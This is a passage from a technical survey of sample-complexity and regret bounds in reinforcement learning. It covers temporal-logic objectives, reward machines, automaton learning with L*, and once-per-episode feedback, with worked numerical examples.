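up to logarithms, where D is the diameter, the expected number of steps between the two states that are hardest to connect. The average loss per step therefore falls to ε after about D²S²A|Φ|/ε² steps. With S = 10, A = 4, D = 20 and ε = 0.1, that is 16 million steps for each representation.

The bound again grows linearly with the length of the list, |Φ|, which is still about 10^14 if Φ contains all five-state automata over four symbols. The bound improves if the representations are nested, as with "the last observation", "the last two observations" and so on, because a visit to a state of the finest representation is also a visit to a state of each coarser one. If the diameter is unknown, a term proportional to |Φ| remains, but it is no longer multiplied by the number of states and actions. Maillard and colleagues thought that a logarithmic dependence on |Φ| was plausible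 if the learner could use experience with one representation to evaluate the others, and hard or impossible if the representations have no states in common. Ortner and colleagues knew of no lower bound for |Φ| in this setting and left the right dependence open.

### When the cost grows only with log N

Two works from 2025 achieve a logarithmic dependence on the number of candidate environments by adding assumptions. *The Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Muehlebach, He and Jordan, 2025) studies a system with a visible state, continuous actions and m candidate rules for how the state changes. At regular intervals, the algorithm picks a candidate at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the candidate's past prediction errors. It then follows that candidate's policy, adding gradually shrinking noise to the actions. The part of the regret due to the number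 of candidates is proportional to ln(m)/Δ, and ln(m) is about 32 for 10^14 candidates.

Δ measures how clearly random noise in the actions shows that a candidate is wrong, and the theorem requires Δ to be positive for every wrong candidate. Under this condition, every step provides evidence about the whole list. In the lock, noise rules out a wrong code only if the learner plays either that code or the true one, so even where Δ is positive it is exponentially small. Muehlebach and colleagues list systems with partly hidden states as future work. *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025), a thesis, also has a confidence parameter that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate transition models, but again for MDPs with visible states.

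A general theory treats exploration and estimation separately. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward a learner must give up, in the worst case, to obtain a given amount of information about which model is true. In the regret bounds that *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) describes, this coefficient multiplies the total estimation error, which is at most log N for a list of N models. *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024) adds a measure of how hard it is to estimate a near-optimal decision, but the resulting upper and lower bounds for a broad class of one-step problems still differ exponentially.

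For the lock with two actions and 20 steps, log N is about 14. If logged data included the correct sequence, the learner could identify the right model immediately. Without such data, it needs half a million episodes for an even chance of success, almost all of them to find that sequence.

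## Goals over an endless run, written in temporal logic

Some objectives have no finite sample bound even when the learner sees the full state, the transitions are Markov and the learner knows the exact objective. These objectives concern an entire endless run, such as "eventually reach the goal" or "visit the goal again and again and never touch the hazard". The value of a policy is the probability that its run meets the objective, so reaching the goal at step ten million counts as much as reaching it at step ten.

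Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for these objectives, which computer scientists introduced in the 1970s to specify how programs should behave. A formula combines facts about the current state, such as "goal" or "hazard", with "and" (∧), "or" and "not" (¬), and with operators for time, including F for "eventually" and G for "always":

- F goal means that the run reaches the goal at some point.
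- G ¬hazard means that the run never touches the hazard.
- GF goal ∧ G ¬hazard means that another visit to the goal always lies ahead, and that the run never touches the hazard.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) expresses three standard control tasks as LTL formulas. Keeping a pole upright on a cart is G up, driving a car out of a valley is F goal, and swinging a pendulum up and holding it there is FG up.

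Every LTL formula describes an ω-regular objective, meaning one that a finite automaton can check on an infinite sequence. An endless run has no last step at which the automaton could accept, so acceptance depends on which states the automaton visits infinitely often. A Büchi automaton, for example, accepts a run if it can visit an accepting state infinitely often. As with the coffee robot, the learner can pair the environment's state with the automaton's state to get an MDP with SQ states, in which some optimal policy needs no further memory. If the learner knew the transition probabilities, it could compute such a policy in time polynomial in the size of this MDP, so the hard part is learning the probabilities well enough.

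### Formulas that a bounded prefix decides

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula can be learned with a PAC guarantee, using a number of samples polynomial in S, A, 1/ε and 1/δ, if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some horizon H, the first H steps always settle whether the run satisfies it. "The light is on now and at the next step" is finitary, with H = 2. F goal and G ¬hazard are not finitary, because a run that has gone a million steps without reaching the goal or touching the hazard may still do either later.

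For a finitary formula, the learner can treat the first H steps as an episode with a reward at the end, so the usual episodic algorithms apply. For all other formulas, the proof uses two small MDPs. Each has a starting state, and a goal and a trap that the agent cannot leave. The objective is F goal, meaning that the agent eventually reaches the goal.

| | Action a, from the start | Action b, from the start |
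|---|---|---|
| First MDP | Goal with probability p, otherwise stay | Trap with probability p, otherwise stay |
| Second MDP | Trap with probability p, otherwise stay | Goal with probability p, otherwise stay |

The optimal value is 1 in both MDPs, however small p is, because an agent that keeps choosing the correct action eventually reaches the goal. But the correct action is a in the first MDP and b in the second.

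Until the learner sees a transition out of the start, both MDPs produce the same data. Every policy leaves the start with probability p at each step, whichever action it picks, so its chances of reaching the goal in the two MDPs add up to 1. For ε below 1/2, no policy is therefore within ε of the best in both. A learner that has seen no exit must fail at least half the time in one of them. The chance of seeing no exit in N steps is at least (1 − p)^N, so a PAC guarantee requires ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or

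N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05, the bound is 2,302 steps when p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million when p = 0.000001. A learner meets the bound exactly by waiting at the start for an exit and tossing a coin if none comes.

Both cases have three states, two actions and the same ε and δ, so a bound that depends only on these four quantities must be the same for both. Any such bound fails when p is small enough. If the bound is ten million steps and p = 10^(−8), the learner has only about a 10% chance of seeing an exit in that time, and in one of the two MDPs it fails at least 45% of the time. The secret code needed exponentially many episodes, but the number was finite for a fixed length. Here no finite number is enough for every p, even if the learner can sample any state and action at will, because only the rare exit is informative.

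The argument extends to every formula that is not finitary. Each one has an endless, repeating run whose outcome a suitable continuation can reverse at any time. For G ¬hazard, the run stays safe, and touching the hazard reverses the outcome. Yang and colleagues label the states of the two MDPs so that waiting at the start produces the repeating run, one exit continues it, and the other reverses the outcome. Where necessary, they replace single states with chains of states. Satisfying the formula then amounts to reaching the goal. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains a weaker version of the theorem, proved independently at about the same time.

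Yang and colleagues also tested existing algorithms on the two-MDP problem with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. Such algorithms can still work well in practice, but a user who doesn't know p can't tell when to stop.

### Discounting and continuous objectives

The usual solution is to discount. If the agent earns γ^t for first reaching the goal at step t, with γ = 0.99, the optimal value in the two MDPs is about 0.09 for p = 0.001 and 0.0001 for p = 0.000001. At ε = 0.01, the learner can ignore the second case, since even the best policy's value is far below ε. Discounting makes such rare events negligible, and the ordinary discounted bounds apply.

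The discounted problem may have a different solution, though. Suppose one action reaches the goal with probability p at each step and carries no risk, while another reaches it immediately half the time and otherwise falls into a trap. Under F goal, repeating the safe action is worth 1 and the risky action 0.5. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.001, the safe action is worth 0.09 and the risky one 0.495, so the discounted learner takes the risk. It prefers the safe action only if 1 − γ < p/(1 − p), which requires γ above roughly 0.999 for p = 0.001 and above 0.999999 for p = 0.000001. Choosing γ correctly therefore requires the same knowledge of p that the learner lacked before. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2021 framework paper shows that no translation of reachability into discounted rewards can preserve even near-optimality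 in general.

Many algorithms for LTL nevertheless use discounted surrogate objectives. In a typical scheme, the agent receives a reward of 1 − γ₁ whenever the automaton enters an accepting state and discounts everything afterwards by γ₁. On other steps, it receives no reward and discounts by γ₂. As both factors approach 1 in a suitable way, the optimal policy for the surrogate becomes optimal for the formula. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proposes a more flexible scheme of this kind that learned faster in its experiments.

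Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, proved that discounted stand-ins for LTL objectives have PAC guarantees when the discount factors are fixed. Their condition, uniform continuity, applies to any objective that assigns a score to each run. It requires that for every ε > 0 there is a horizon H such that any two runs that agree for H steps have scores within ε of each other. An LTL formula scores each run 0 or 1, so it meets the condition exactly when it is finitary. A discounted sum meets the condition even though no finite prefix fully determines its value.

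The proof cuts each run after H steps and completes it by repeating one fixed state and action forever. The learner gets the score of the completed run as a reward at step H, treats every history as a state, and runs an episodic algorithm. If a program can compute the score to any precision by reading the run, a program can also compute H. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

This guarantee ensures that a finite number of samples is enough, but not that learning is efficient. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the proof needs H = 757. For 10 states and 4 actions, the number of histories of that length has more than 1,200 digits. Yang and colleagues deliberately dropped the requirement that the bound be polynomial. When a known automaton computes the rewards, as in the reward machines of the next section, the product MDP avoids this exponential growth.

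### Knowing how rare a transition can be

A learner can instead keep the original formula and use knowledge of the environment, such as a lower bound p_min on the probability of every possible transition. If it tries an action n times in some state, the chance that a given possible transition stays unseen is at most (1 − p_min)^n. This falls below 1% after 4,603 tries for p_min = 0.001, and after 4.6 million for p_min = 0.000001. The learner can therefore find out with high confidence, in finite time, which transitions exist.

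With probability 1, every run eventually stays within an end component, a set of states among which the agent can keep moving forever. An agent that knows which transitions are possible can combine the graph of these transitions with the automaton to find the end components in which it can satisfy the formula. It then has to reach one of these and avoid the others, which requires estimates of the transition probabilities but no further reasoning about the endless run.

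Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, turn this into an algorithm that first learns the graph. In each episode, it then follows the policy that looks best under the most favourable probabilities consistent with the data, and restarts if the episode passes a deadline. The regret, here the total shortfall in satisfaction probability over K episodes, grows as √K. The learner can stop when the bound on the average shortfall is small enough.

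The constants depend heavily on p_min^S, the probability of the least likely path through all S states. For 10 states, p_min = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 episodes, the bound on the longest episode is nearly 8 trillion steps. The algorithm computes its deadlines from the data, so they can be much shorter in a benign environment. Palasamudram and colleagues also point out that a learner with such a regret bound may return non-optimal policies infinitely often, as long as the average shortfall goes to zero.

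### Knowing how long a run takes to settle

A small p_min is harmless if the rare transitions don't matter, so a parameter that measures the actual delay can be far more informative. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses the ε-recurrence time T. For one policy, T is the smallest number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has entered a set of states it will never leave and visited each of them twice. For the MDP, T is the largest of these values over all policies that depend only on the current state of the product. In the two-MDP problem with ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000 for p = 0.001 and 3 million for p = 0.000001.

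The ω-PAC algorithm adapts R-Max to runs of T steps and needs T as an input. It counts a state-action pair as known after k tries. In its model, each unknown pair leads to a fictitious state that satisfies the objective forever, whereas in R-Max that state gives the maximal reward. The algorithm stops when its policy can reach only known pairs within T steps.

The threshold k is about S²T²/ε², up to logarithms, which makes every estimated probability accurate to within ε/(ST). Over T steps, the errors then add up to at most about ε. The returned policy is within 6ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of steps at which the current policy is more than 9ε from the best is at most

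Õ(S³AT³/ε⁴).

This bound is polynomial in all its parameters but very loose. In the two-MDP problem with p = 0.001 and ε = 0.05, it gives about 2 × 10^17 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, to learn a policy within 0.45 of the best. The lower bound for that accuracy is 2,302 steps at δ = 0.05.

Perez and colleagues tested the algorithm on a small grid with a trap, where the agent had to visit two cells again and again. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. At ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k requires about 71 million tries per state-action pair. The run took about 40 minutes. Every policy they observed was optimal, so they suspect k is larger than necessary.

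If only p_min is known, T can be bounded by T ≤ 2S log(ε/2)/log(1 − p_min^S). On the grid, where the smallest transition probability is 0.2, this bound is about 22 billion, compared with T = 19. Estimating T directly, when possible, is therefore much better than deriving it from p_min.

For objectives of the form F goal, the expected conditional distance L, which is the average number of steps to the goal among runs that reach it, plays a similar role. At most a fraction ε/2 of the successful runs take longer than 2L/ε steps, so the learner can cut runs off at that point. For p = 0.001, L is 1,000, and at ε = 0.1 the cut-off is 20,000 steps. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) applies the expected conditional distance to games in which players take turns.

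*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) obtains near-optimal bounds on the number of samples needed to learn to visit certain states again and again under a constraint, if the learner can sample any state and action at will. It leaves general ω-regular objectives to future work.

### Average reward and guarantees without a deadline

The long-run average reward doesn't discount the future, so it seems a better match for these objectives. But the reward must be able to depend on earlier transitions. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) gives the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. If the reward depends only on the current transition, a car that visits once and then circles forever has the same average as a car that circles forever without visiting, because a single visit has no effect on an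 infinite average.

The paper solves this with a reward machine that tracks the automaton's state and records which transitions have occurred. It gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent stays in a loop that satisfies the objective, judging by the transitions recorded so far. A policy that maximises the average reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, whatever the transition probabilities. The machine can be exponentially large because it must record sets of transitions. If the learner knows in advance which transitions are possible, a machine about as large as the automaton is enough.

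This translation doesn't restore a PAC guarantee. If the reward is 1 per step at the goal and 0 elsewhere, the two MDPs are as hard for average reward as for F goal. The paper instead proves learning in the limit, by solving a series of discounted problems. The k-th problem has discount factor 1 − 1/k, accuracy 1/k and failure probability 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every policy is optimal.

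Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, give a method that learns without restarts. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other (or a slightly weaker condition), and that no finite prefix of a run can ruin the objective. GF goal meets the second assumption, but G ¬hazard doesn't. Pairing the environment with an automaton can create dead ends that the environment itself doesn't have, so they build a reward machine that keeps the product connected. They prove that the method converges but, again, don't bound how long it takes.

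Palasamudram and colleagues obtain a similar result for reaching a goal by guessing p_min. In stage k, their algorithm assumes p_min = 1/2^k and aims for accuracy 1/2^k with failure probability 1/2^k. For p_min = 0.001 the guess is low enough from stage 10, and for p_min = 0.000001 from stage 20. Once the accuracy is also finer than the gap between the best policy and the next best, every successful stage returns an exactly optimal policy. With probability 1, only finitely many stages fail. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the algorithm never determines when its guess and accuracy have become small enough.

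On nine standard benchmarks, the algorithm's policies typically stopped improving at stage 2. On one of them, a model of philosophers competing for shared forks, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the optimal value began to converge only around stage 16, so it had found an optimal policy long before it could have certified that the policy was optimal.

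## Rewards of known form: reward machines and whole-episode scores

With discounting or a fixed episode length, events in the distant future no longer rule out a guarantee, but the reward's dependence on the past remains a difficulty. A non-Markovian reward decision process is an environment with Markov transitions and a history-dependent reward. The secret code of actions is one example, so a learner can't have a useful guarantee unless it knows something about the form of the reward. It may know that a reward machine issues the reward, or that a formula with a limited number of unknown weights scores each episode.

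### Pairing the state with the machine's state

*Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (Bourel, Jonsson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot patrolling a grid of four rooms. The robot earns 1 each time it completes a tour of the corners A, B, C and D in that order. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and to each side with probability 0.15. The robot's best move depends on both its location and which corner it must visit next. In the middle of the grid, for example, it should head for B if it has just come from A, and for C if it has just come from B. A reward machine with four states, one for each corner, tracks which corner is next.

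A labelling function L turns each step in the environment into an event that the machine can read, such as "reached B" or "nothing". Let τ(q, e) be the state to which the machine moves from q on event e. The pair (s, q) then changes according to

P(s′, q′ | s, q, a) = P(s′ | s, a) if q′ = τ(q, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise.

As with the coffee robot, the pairs form an ordinary MDP with SQ states, the product MDP. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (Rens and Raskin, 2020) states that every policy has the same expected value in the product as in the original environment. The best policy for the product is therefore the best of all policies, including those that use the whole history. Any MDP algorithm can search for it if the robot can track q. If the robot doesn't know the machine, a monitor that comes with the task may supply q.

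Running R-Max on the product is correct but wasteful. Suppose the robot learns, while heading for B, that it tends to slip to the left at a certain doorway. R-Max records this only for the machine state "B is next", so the robot has to learn it again on the way to C, D and A. With ten machine states, R-Max learns the same movement probabilities ten times, even though the machine affects only the reward and not the robot's movements.

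### Learning the physics once

An algorithm called QR-Max, by Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*, avoids this by splitting the product's transitions into two factors:

P(s′, q′ | s, q, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · P(q′ | q, s′).

Here the machine reads the state that the agent has just entered. QR-Max keeps one set of counts for each factor:

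1. After each step, it adds the observed move to the counts for (s, a), and the observed change of machine state to the counts for (q, s′).
2. It marks (s, a) as known after m_E tries, and (q, s′) as known after m_Q tries. If the machine is deterministic, m_Q = 1 is enough.
3. Every triple (s, q, a) starts with the same optimistic value as in R-Max. It keeps this value until (s, a) is known and (q, s′) is also known for every next state s′ seen so far.
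4. Whenever a pair becomes known, QR-Max recomputes its policy by value iteration.

The agent needs to see q after each step, but it doesn't need to know the rule τ in advance.

The guarantee follows the argument for R-Max. A suboptimal policy tends to run into something unknown, which can happen only about as often as there are visits left to make, and that number is

SA·m_E + SQ·m_Q

for QR-Max, compared with SQA·m for R-Max on the product. Take 225 states, 4 actions, 10 machine states, m = m_E = 100 and m_Q = 1. QR-Max needs 90,000 + 2,250 = 92,250 visits, and R-Max needs 900,000. For rewards between 0 and 1, the full bound on suboptimal steps multiplies the number of visits by d/p, up to a logarithm, where d = log(2/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ) is how far ahead the proof looks and p = ε(1 − γ)/2 is the chance of an escape into the unknown.

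The value of 100 is only for illustration. The proof requires far more tries of each state-action pair, because small errors in the transition probabilities add up over the effective horizon. For ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and 225 states, it requires about a billion. Trapasso and colleagues used 39 in their experiments, a value they chose empirically. The results below are evidence that sharing the counts helps, but the theorem doesn't cover these runs.

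The experiments took place on grids where moves sometimes slip, and the agent had to run errands in an office. On the 10 × 10 grid, for example, it had to fetch a letter from the opposite corner, return to the start for a coffee and take both to the office. Training stopped when a statistical test on 10,000 episodes per policy no longer found a difference between the learned policy and the one computed from the true model. The numbers are average training steps over 10 runs:

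| Task | QR-Max | R-Max on the product | UCBVI on the product | QRM, given the machine | QR-Max, given the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter and coffee, 10 × 10 | 14,483 | 49,759 | 142,015 | 162,040 | 4,150 |
| Long errand, 12 × 9 | 24,222 | 272,080 | 250,800 | 225,140 | 3,125 |
| Long errand, 15 × 15 | 159,597 | 1,581,301 | 1,410,000 | 891,160 | 5,806 |
| Two coffee machines, 15 × 15 | 20,150 | 82,000 | 80,160 | 9,910,340 | 5,630 |

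UCBVI is a standard optimistic algorithm for episodic MDPs, and the table shows the best of its three variants. QRM is a version of Q-learning that uses each step to update its estimates for all reward machine states. In the last task, the agent gets a reward of 1 at a nearby coffee machine and 1,000 at a distant one, and QRM kept going to the nearby one for millions of steps.

QR-Max needed about a quarter as many steps as R-Max on the two shorter tasks and about a tenth as many on the long errand, which has more machine states. This is roughly what the count of visits predicts. Knowing the machine in advance made QR-Max between 3 and 27 times faster (last column), which is surprising because learning the machine accounts for only 2,250 of the 92,250 visits in the worked example. The count probably understates the work of learning the machine because it leaves out the steps spent travelling.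 An optimistic agent has to go to every cell in every machine state to see that nothing happens there, and the later machine states take a long time to reach.

The stopping rule is lenient, since failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. The discount factor is also too low for the longest task. On the 15 × 15 grid, the best policy takes about 156 steps to finish the long errand, and with γ = 0.9 a reward that far away is discounted to less than one ten-millionth of its value at the start. An agent that never finished the errand would therefore satisfy a guarantee with ε = 0.1 at the start.

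### Regret bounds that do not multiply by Q

Results on regret show the same saving. Bourel and colleagues study an agent that knows the machine, never restarts and tries to maximize its long-run average reward. Over T steps its regret grows as √(c·SA·T), where c measures how quickly the agent can get around the product. Their bounds are smaller than those of general algorithms on the product by a factor between √Q and Q^(3/2). With 10 machine states, the bound on regret is 3 to 32 times smaller, and the bound on the number of steps needed to reach a given average loss is 10 to 1,000 times smaller.

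Part of this gain comes from a refined measure of distance, the RM-restricted diameter. The ordinary diameter of the patrol's product MDP includes the time for a complete tour, because the robot can only return to an earlier machine state by going all the way round. But a single step advances the machine by at most one state, so a wrong estimate for that step can't delay the robot by a complete tour. The RM-restricted diameter accounts for this, and in some environments it is smaller than the ordinary diameter by a factor of about Q.

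Machines can also be random. A door may open only after several swipes of a card, for example, so the same event sometimes changes the machine's state and sometimes doesn't. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* covers such machines when the agent can see the machine's state but doesn't know the probabilities. If at most E events matter in any machine state, the regret of one version of its algorithm grows as

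D·√((S²A + Q²E)·T),

compared with D·QS·√(AT) for a similar algorithm on the product, where D is the product's diameter. With S = 225, A = 4, Q = 10 and E = 4, the factors that multiply D√T are about 450 and 4,500. As with QR-Max, the cost of the machine is added to the cost of the environment instead of multiplying it.

For episodes of H steps and a random machine with known probabilities, Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, prove that the regret over T steps in total is at most about

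√(HSAT) + H²S²A^(3/2) + H√T,

up to logarithms. Q appears only inside a logarithm. Their algorithm estimates one distribution of next states for each (s, a), and works out how much the expected future reward varies with the next state, given the current machine state. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty based on this variation. The machine's own randomness adds nothing to the bonus, because the agent knows the machine's probabilities.

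The first term of Lin and Zhang's bound matches the lower bound, but the second is larger until the number of episodes is very large. With S = 225, A = 4 and H = 50, the second term raises the number of episodes needed to guarantee an average loss of 1 per episode to about a billion, while the first alone would require only 2.25 million. The general episodic bound SAH³/ε², applied to a product with 10 machine states, also gives about a billion. Lin and Zhang's bound is better at finer accuracy. For ε = 0.1, it gives about 10 billion episodes, compared with about 110 billion for the general bound.

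Their second result separates learning the transitions from learning the rewards. The agent first explores without seeing any rewards. After about S⁵A³H²G²/ε² episodes, where G is the highest possible total reward, its estimated transitions are accurate enough for every reward function, however it depends on the history. This is because a small error in a transition probability changes the value of any policy by at most that error times G, weighted by how often the policy reaches that state and action. The agent then needs to be told the reward function, and it needs a planner to find a good policy, which may take exponential time. So when transitions are Markov, the difficulty of learning history-dependent rewards doesn't come from unknown transitions. For example, an agent that has explored in this way and is then told the secret code can play it.

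### When nobody supplies the machine

If the agent neither knows the machine nor sees its state, the secret code example is again possible, so no bound can be polynomial in the size of the machine alone. Bourel and colleagues note that an unknown machine turns the problem into a POMDP, for which guarantees are weaker. The agent can still try to learn the machine from its experience.

The classical tool for this is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It identifies a finite automaton by asking a teacher two kinds of question. In a membership query, it asks whether a sequence earns the reward. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a sequence that the automaton misclassifies. L* keeps a list of sequences that represent states and a list of endings for telling them apart. It treats two sequences as the same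 state until some ending on the list earns the reward after one and not after the other.

Here is how it finds the coffee robot's automaton, following the version that Gaon and Brafman describe:

1. L* starts with only the empty sequence. No single event earns a reward, so one state seems to be enough, and L* proposes an automaton that never gives a reward.
2. The teacher replies with the counterexample "request, delivery".
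3. L* adds "request" to its states and "delivery" to its endings, because a delivery earns a reward after a request but not at the start.
4. L* extends each state by each possible event and looks for a match. "Request, delivery" has just earned a reward, unlike either of the existing states, so L* adds it as a third state. Every other extension matches a state on the list.
5. L* proposes an automaton with three states, and the teacher confirms it.

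The earlier table for the coffee robot had only two states because it attached the reward to a transition and not to a state.

L* needs at most about k² + kmQ² queries for k events, Q states and counterexamples of length at most m, according to *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020). For five states, four events and m = 10, that is about 1,000 queries, while a list of all such automata has about 10^14 entries. The number is this low because a teacher answers the queries. A reinforcement learning agent has no teacher, so it has to get the answers by acting.

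To answer a membership query, the agent has to produce the queried sequence. In one of Gaon and Brafman's test environments, a 5 × 5 grid, each move works as intended with probability 0.6, so a query that requires 20 successful moves in a row would succeed about once in 27,000 attempts. Their implementation gives up after a fixed number of attempts and records the sequence as unrewarded, which may be wrong. Rens and colleagues assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities, so it can compute the policy most likely to produce the sequence, or the one that produces it soonest on average. Their machine also reads events instead of individual states, so the agent can take any route between two events.

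Equivalence queries are harder, because nobody can confirm that an automaton is right. The agent acts on its current automaton until a reward contradicts it. In the secret-code problem, the first proposed automaton never predicts a reward, which is wrong for only one sequence. With two actions and 20 steps, an agent that acts at random needs about a million episodes on average to find that sequence. L* still needs only a polynomial number of queries, but answering one of them takes exponentially long.

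This is why Gaon and Brafman prove only convergence in the limit. Their theorem applies if some finite automaton describes the reward, the agent tries every action in every state with at least some minimum probability, and the underlying learning algorithm converges. With probability 1, the agent then eventually acts optimally. The proof uses the fact that each sequence the agent needs has some positive probability on every attempt, and that L* makes a limited number of queries. But that probability can be one in a million or far smaller, and the theorem doesn't bound how long the agent waits. The agent also can't tell when it has finished, because it can't distinguish a correct automaton from a wrong one whose counterexample hasn't turned up yet.

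A finite bound needs a lower limit on these probabilities. If exploration finds a counterexample to any wrong proposal with probability at least c per episode, about log(1/δ)/c episodes are enough to check a proposal. For c = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 that is about 3,000 episodes.

Rens and colleagues avoid the problem by setting a weaker goal, which is to reach a value that a domain expert says the agent should be able to achieve. If the expected reward under the agent's current automaton is lower, the agent acts at random until it finds a counterexample and then returns to L*. The expected reward eventually reaches the expert's value, provided that the agent can reset the environment at any time. The expert's value replaces the missing confirmation, but here too there is no limit on how long the agent may need.

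In Gaon and Brafman's experiments, the performance of L* depended heavily on whether the agent could answer its queries. They compared it with EDSM, which makes no queries but builds a large tree from the recorded episodes and merges states that seem compatible. L* did much better than EDSM in a bandit problem, where the agent only chooses between arms and can play any sequence at will, with a reward that required playing arm 1 four times and then arm 3. On the grid, one reward was for picking fruit after cleaning up all the stains. EDSM came close to the best policy after roughly 8 million steps, while L* made little progress because the agent could rarely produce the sequences it queried. L* did better than EDSM on a grid task with a short condition, picking fruit straight after two moves to the right. After about 10 million steps, L* matched the policy of an agent that knew the automaton,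 while EDSM got stuck.

More recent methods search differently but have similar guarantees. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, use a solver for logical constraints to find the smallest automaton that fits the informative episodes so far, and search again whenever a new episode contradicts it. They apply this to environments where a hidden sequence of events permanently changes the transitions. They assume that for every wrong automaton some reachable episode exposes the error, and prove that the agent's automaton eventually becomes correct with probability 1. Again there is no bound on how long this takes, because the assumption sets no minimum probability for the revealing episode.

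A learner can also use demonstrations. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) studies a learner that knows the MDP, an upper limit on the machine's size, and how an optimal agent behaves after every history up to a certain length. The aim is to recover a machine that leads to the same policy, even when the learner doesn't know which events the machine reads. In the secret-code problem, such a demonstration would reveal the code in one episode.

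### One score for the whole episode

People often find it easier to judge a whole attempt than each step of it. Someone can see whether a robot has folded a pile of clothes properly, but would struggle to score each movement of its arm. With whole-episode scoring, the learner gets only one number at the end of each episode, along with a record of what it did. If the score can be any function of the episode, this is the secret-code problem again. The problem becomes learnable if the score has a known form with a limited number of unknown weights.

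The simplest form is a sum. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, consider an ordinary MDP in which the learner sees only the total reward of each episode. Each episode gives an equation,

score = Σ n(s, a) · r(s, a) + noise,

where n(s, a) is the number of times the agent used action a in state s. There are SA unknown rewards. Suppose one episode visits pair x twice and pair y once and scores 1.3, and another visits x once and y twice and scores 1.1. Without noise, r(x) must be 0.5 and r(y) must be 0.3. With noise, the learner finds the rewards that fit all the scores best by least squares. The partial-credit version of the secret code, which took only 21 episodes, works in the same way.

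The number of weights limits how often the learner can be badly wrong. If an episode is a mixture of patterns that earlier episodes covered, the learner can predict its score. If the prediction is uncertain, the episode must contain something new, and its score reduces the uncertainty in that direction. With d weights there are only d independent directions, so the number of episodes needed to remove the uncertainty depends on d, not on the number of possible histories. The learner may never determine some weights individually, for example if two pairs always occur together, but this does no harm because every policy then collects both rewards or neither.

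The learner explores by preferring policies whose scores are still uncertain. If it knows the transitions, its regret over K episodes can be as low as SAH√K, but finding the right policy in each episode is computationally hard. Efroni and colleagues therefore use Thompson sampling for the rewards, which only requires solving an ordinary MDP in each episode. When the transitions are also unknown, they add a bonus for uncertain transitions, and the regret is at most about S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K.

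For 10 states, 4 actions, 20 steps and ε = 1, this second bound is about 5 billion episodes. The best bound for a learner that sees every reward is 320,000, and the bound for known transitions is 640,000. Less detailed feedback may therefore increase the number of episodes needed by much less than the efficient algorithm's guarantee suggests.

In this model the best policy is the same as in the ordinary MDP, and only the feedback is coarser. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, study a case in which the objective itself depends on the history. The learner gets a single label at the end, success or failure, and the probability of success is

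1/(1 + e^(−z)), with z = w · φ(episode).

Here φ is a known function that describes the episode by d numbers, and w contains the d unknown weights.

Even if z is a sum over the steps of the episode, the best action may depend on the total so far. Suppose that in the last step the agent can either leave z unchanged or take a gamble that adds or subtracts 3 with equal probability. If z is −3, leaving it unchanged succeeds with probability 0.05 and gambling with 0.25. If z is 3, leaving it unchanged succeeds with probability 0.95 and gambling with 0.75. The agent should therefore gamble only when z is negative, even though the state can be the same in both cases.

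Chatterji and colleagues estimate the weights w by logistic regression and add bonuses for uncertainty about the weights and the transitions. Their regret bound grows as √K and is polynomial in S, A, H, d and a parameter κ. The part of the bound that comes from the weights implies on the order of κd⁷/ε² episodes. The factor d⁷ is 78,125 for d = 5, but about 2 × 10^20 in the example above with a separate weight for every state, action and step, where d is 800. The guarantee is therefore useful only if a few features describe what matters.

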